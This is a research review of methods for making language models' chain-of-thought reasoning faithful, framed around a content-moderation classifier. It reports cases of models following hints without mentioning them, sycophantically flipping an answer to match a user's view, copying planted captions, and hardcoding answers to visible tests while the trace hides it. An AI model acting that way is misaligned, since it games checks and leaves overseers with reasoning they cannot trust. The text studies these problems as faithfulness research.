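Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Their method, ACRE, addresses cases where the reasoning supports one option and the model picks another. They examined the responses of an existing model, Video-R1-7B, on a video test called MMVU. In 18.4% of cases the reasoning was right but the answer was wrong, and in 2.5% the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong.

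ACRE makes the model answer twice. The model writes a trace and picks an option, then picks again after seeing the same trace with the options reordered. If the trace ends with "so the answer is C" and the model copies the letter, it will probably pick a different option the second time. The table shows the bonus for each outcome and the total when the first choice is correct, which adds the usual 1. It excludes format and length rewards.

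| First choice | Second choice | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

These weights penalise inconsistency very little, deducting only 0.1 when the model fails to repeat a right answer. In a group of four rollouts with totals of 2, 1.9, 0.9 and 0, the advantages are +0.98, +0.86, −0.37 and −1.47, whereas a label-only reward would give +1, +1, −1 and −1. ACRE therefore does little to discourage lucky guesses. It mainly protects reasoning that supported the right option when the model's first choice was wrong, which was the more common fault in Video-R1-7B. Cutting the 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.7, which penalises inconsistency more heavily, lowered accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to just under 64%.

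Compared with ordinary GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on three video tests and 1.5 points on two mathematics tests. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Accuracy on the other two video tests rose by 0.3 and 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare different weights, so the result on that test may be somewhat inflated. But even with the worst weights they tried, accuracy was 62.9%, still higher than with GRPO.

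The method would suit a judge that picks the better of two answers, because a developer can swap their order. The judge's trace would have to identify each answer by its content, since "answer A" would refer to the other answer after the swap. Shuffling is less useful for the labels "violates" and "allowed", whose order seldom matters. It also cannot catch the keyword classifier, because the word "aimbot" would still be in the input on the second pass and the classifier would give the same label regardless of the trace.

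### Letting other models finish the reasoning

A different test of reasoning is whether other models can follow it to the same answer. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this test as a reward in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. One model, the speaker, reasons through a question and answers it. The training program cuts the speaker's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines, and three other models, the listeners, continue from each cut. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the speaker's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

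They trained on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested on four other sets of multiple-choice problems, mostly in logic. The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B, calculated from the published results. The third column shows how often the model cited a hint that had changed its answer. The last two columns run from 0 to 1. A higher score means the model needed more of its trace to answer correctly, or that mistakes planted in the trace affected its answers more.

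| Reward | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Needs the trace | Affected by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Agreement plus right answers | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Agreement, then imitation of right answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

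Rewarding agreement improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about three points. This may be because the listeners see the question as well as the trace, so a speaker can get them to agree by giving the answer most models would give anyway, which is often wrong on hard problems. With two labels, the listeners would also agree about half the time by guessing.

When the two rewards were added together, accuracy and hint citation both fell below their starting values. The published formula gives up to nine points for agreement and only three for a right answer, so other weights might have kept accuracy higher. But the weighting does not explain why the model also cited hints less often.

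The remedy, called REMUL, was to train the two goals separately. After reinforcement learning for agreement, the researchers fine-tuned the model on right answers and excluded the reasoning tokens from the loss. This recovered the lost accuracy and kept over half of the gain on each measure of faithfulness. Losing some faithfulness is unsurprising, because training the model to give a right answer after reasoning that supports a wrong one teaches it to ignore the reasoning.

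The gains are small, and the citation measure counts only questions on which the hint changed the answer. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions. When Sivakumaran and colleagues applied REMUL to training questions from FOLIO, one of the logic tests, accuracy on that test rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but hint citation fell from 63.0% to 61.3%. This result is discouraging for moderation, because a forum would normally train a classifier on its own posts.

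### Helping a reader predict the label

Training can also use the prediction test, in which a reader sees a trace and guesses the model's label on a changed input. If a classifier flags a post because the account is new, a trace that includes this reason helps the reader predict that the classifier would allow the same post from an old account.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts of Stanford, turns this test into a training method. Another model, the simulator, takes the reader's place. When the simulator guesses wrong, the model under training rewrites its trace to state what influenced it, with up to ten attempts to get a correct guess. Training then makes the rewritten trace more likely and the original less likely. In the main experiments with cues, the method relies more on these corrected traces than on trial and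 error.

All the questions had two options, which makes these results the most relevant to classification among the successes. On four datasets covering logic, ethics and law, the researchers added cues such as a user's opinion and measured

√(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points, averaged over five runs. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

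The method does not stop a model from using a cue. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it was not wrong. The trained model argues that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers "No". On the forum, moderators would learn that an account's age had affected a decision, but the classifier would still use it.

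Rewriting worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward. On general-knowledge questions, rewriting scored 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On kinds of cue absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it almost unchanged.

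The gains were much smaller when the second input was a related question written by a language model, such as one about the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with related questions, and training on related questions did not help with cues. Cues against an option were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A developer would therefore need to anticipate each kind of influence that matters and have training examples for it.

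Hase and Potts report that accuracy usually fell by one or two points, which they attribute to the lack of any reward for right answers.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how GRPO adjusts the model. (This is a different Jia from the co-author of the theorem on outcome supervision.) They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

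- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

The first two conditions are easy to meet in content moderation. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so a trace that fully determines the label satisfies both. The trace "This post violates the policy" does this however the model reached that conclusion, and only the third condition could detect the keyword classifier.

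GRPO recomputes each token's probability before it updates the model's weights, and the four new methods intervene during this recomputation. The first hides the prompt from the answer tokens, so the model has to get the answer from its trace. The second lets the answer tokens read the prompt but blocks learning through that connection. The third, CoT Gradient, allows only the reasoning tokens to contribute directly to the weight update. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

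On arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to follow the hint and seldom mentioned it. All four methods made the model mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it noticeably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

In a second experiment, a model was meant to repair a program but could earn the reward by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. Ordinary GRPO taught it to do this without showing any sign of it in its reasoning. None of the methods stopped the hardcoding. Three made it visible in the reasoning, but blocking the learning signal did not.

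A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints gave a similar result. It was as accurate with CoT Gradient as with ordinary GRPO and followed wrong hints about as often. With CoT Gradient, however, around 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected that hint, while this share fell during training with ordinary GRPO.

This approach avoids the main objection to grading the reasoning, because nothing scores it. But none of the tasks was classification, and a shortcut could still affect the trace. The trace can still draw on the prompt, so the model could write "this is an offer" only because the prompt contains "aimbot", then take its label from the trace. The label would depend on the reasoning, but the trace wouldn't show the keyword's influence.

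### A consistency reward that encouraged copying

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models (VLMs) answering mostly multiple-choice questions about images. As ordinary GRPO made a model more accurate, its answers tended to agree less often with its reasoning. The researchers then rewarded a right answer only if a language model judged that the reasoning supported it. Used alone, this reward kept answers and reasoning in agreement.

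Training became unstable when the consistency reward was combined with training against misleading text. To teach the model to check text against the image, a caption or the opening of a chain of thought was added in 40% of cases, and this added text was right half the time. With the consistency reward, the model often just copied it.

One test image shows carrot sticks, but the added caption calls them celery. A model trained on misleading text without the consistency reward described the picture and answered "carrot sticks". A second model, trained on misleading text with the reward, repeated the caption in one sentence and answered "celery sticks". On a yes-or-no question, this second model answered "right", a word from the planted reasoning.

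Zhao and colleagues think the reward encouraged copying the added text too strongly. When that text is right, copying it produces a trace and an answer that are correct and agree with each other, so the model gets the full reward. Examining the image again gives the model more chances to contradict itself. A moderation classifier could learn something similar from posts that include claims such as "the moderators approved this sale".

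This reward also never tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. The judge compared the text of the trace with the answer, so a model that decided on its answer first and then wrote matching reasons would pass. The researchers say that by "faithfulness" they mean only this agreement.

### A dependence reward with no measurable effect

The closest experiment to moderation gave the least encouraging result. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a group conversation or stay silent. This is two-label classification, and speaking is right only about 13% of the time, so the labels are unbalanced, as they are on most platforms. The reward was

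r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

where dep is 1 if the model's decision with its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning stops partway, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of this apparent dependence was on having reasoning there at all, because the model tended to speak almost every time its usual reasoning was disrupted. Mendi and Bent therefore estimate dependence on content as the difference between the two figures, which was 0.126 before training. The table shows that difference after three training runs with each reward.

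| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Right decisions and dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The dependence reward has the higher average, but the difference is only about one standard error, and both averages are below the starting value. The three runs with the ordinary reward differ from one another by more than the two averages differ. Comparing only the second runs would have made the dependence reward look very effective.

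The reward also partly conflicted with the measure. The model earned the bonus when cutting its reasoning changed the decision, but Mendi and Bent subtract those changes when they calculate dependence on content. If training had increased those changes without altering the effect of filler, the measured dependence would have fallen. The experiment is good evidence against this bonus but much weaker evidence against rewarding dependence in general.

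The stated reasons appeared to improve. The share that named the right kind of reason to speak, such as correcting a factual error, rose from 37.8% before training to 42.5% with the ordinary reward and 47.4% with the dependence reward. The categories were hard to apply, and two human annotators agreed on only 38.3% of a sample. Still, the results show how training could make a trace look better to a reader without measurably changing how much the decision relied on it.

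### Why the results differ

Some of the best results come from measuring the same behavior that training rewarded. On MMVU, the model made the same choice after shuffling on 74.6% of questions with ACRE, up from 49.8% with GRPO. The share of answers that a separate judge rated as matching their reasoning rose less, from 79.7% to 82.8%. That share was 82.3% before any reinforcement learning, so on this measure ACRE did little more than reverse the decline under GRPO. The contrast was sharper when Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model for citing hints. The model cited them far more often but became less accurate and less sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning.

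Controls for content explain another part of the difference. Hase and Potts compared their simulator with one that could not see the reasoning, and gave more weight to traces that had helped or misled the simulator. *Why2Speak* used neutral filler to evaluate the model but not to calculate its reward. REMUL could add a similar check by having the listeners also answer without a trace, and crediting the speaker only for the additional agreement its trace produced.

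It is hard to make a model rely on its reasoning if it can do the task without any. In *Why2Speak*, a version trained to decide directly had a macro-F1 of 0.620, compared with 0.536 for the untrained model with reasoning. A model can report what influenced its answer without relying on its reasoning in this way, which may be why Hase and Potts got large gains on short two-option questions. For many moderation tasks, honest reporting may be a more realistic goal than reliance on reasoning.

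Even a well-controlled reward for dependence can penalise good reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes removing a random reasoning step and rewarding the model if its answer changes. But a content-moderation classifier might give two reasons for removing a post, either of which would be enough. Deleting one reason should leave the label unchanged, so the classifier would lose reward even though the second reason made its argument stronger.

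Mendi and Bent suggest basing future rewards on changes to the content of the reasoning. For the aimbot post, the training program could replace "the post offers an aimbot for sale" in the trace with "the post asks how to report a seller", and separately reword the original sentence without changing its meaning. The classifier would get the bonus if the replacement changed its label and the rewording did not. However, a classifier that kept the right label by checking the false sentence against the post would lose the bonus. Editing the post to match the false sentence would remove that penalty, but the label could then change because of the post, even if the classifier did not use its trace.
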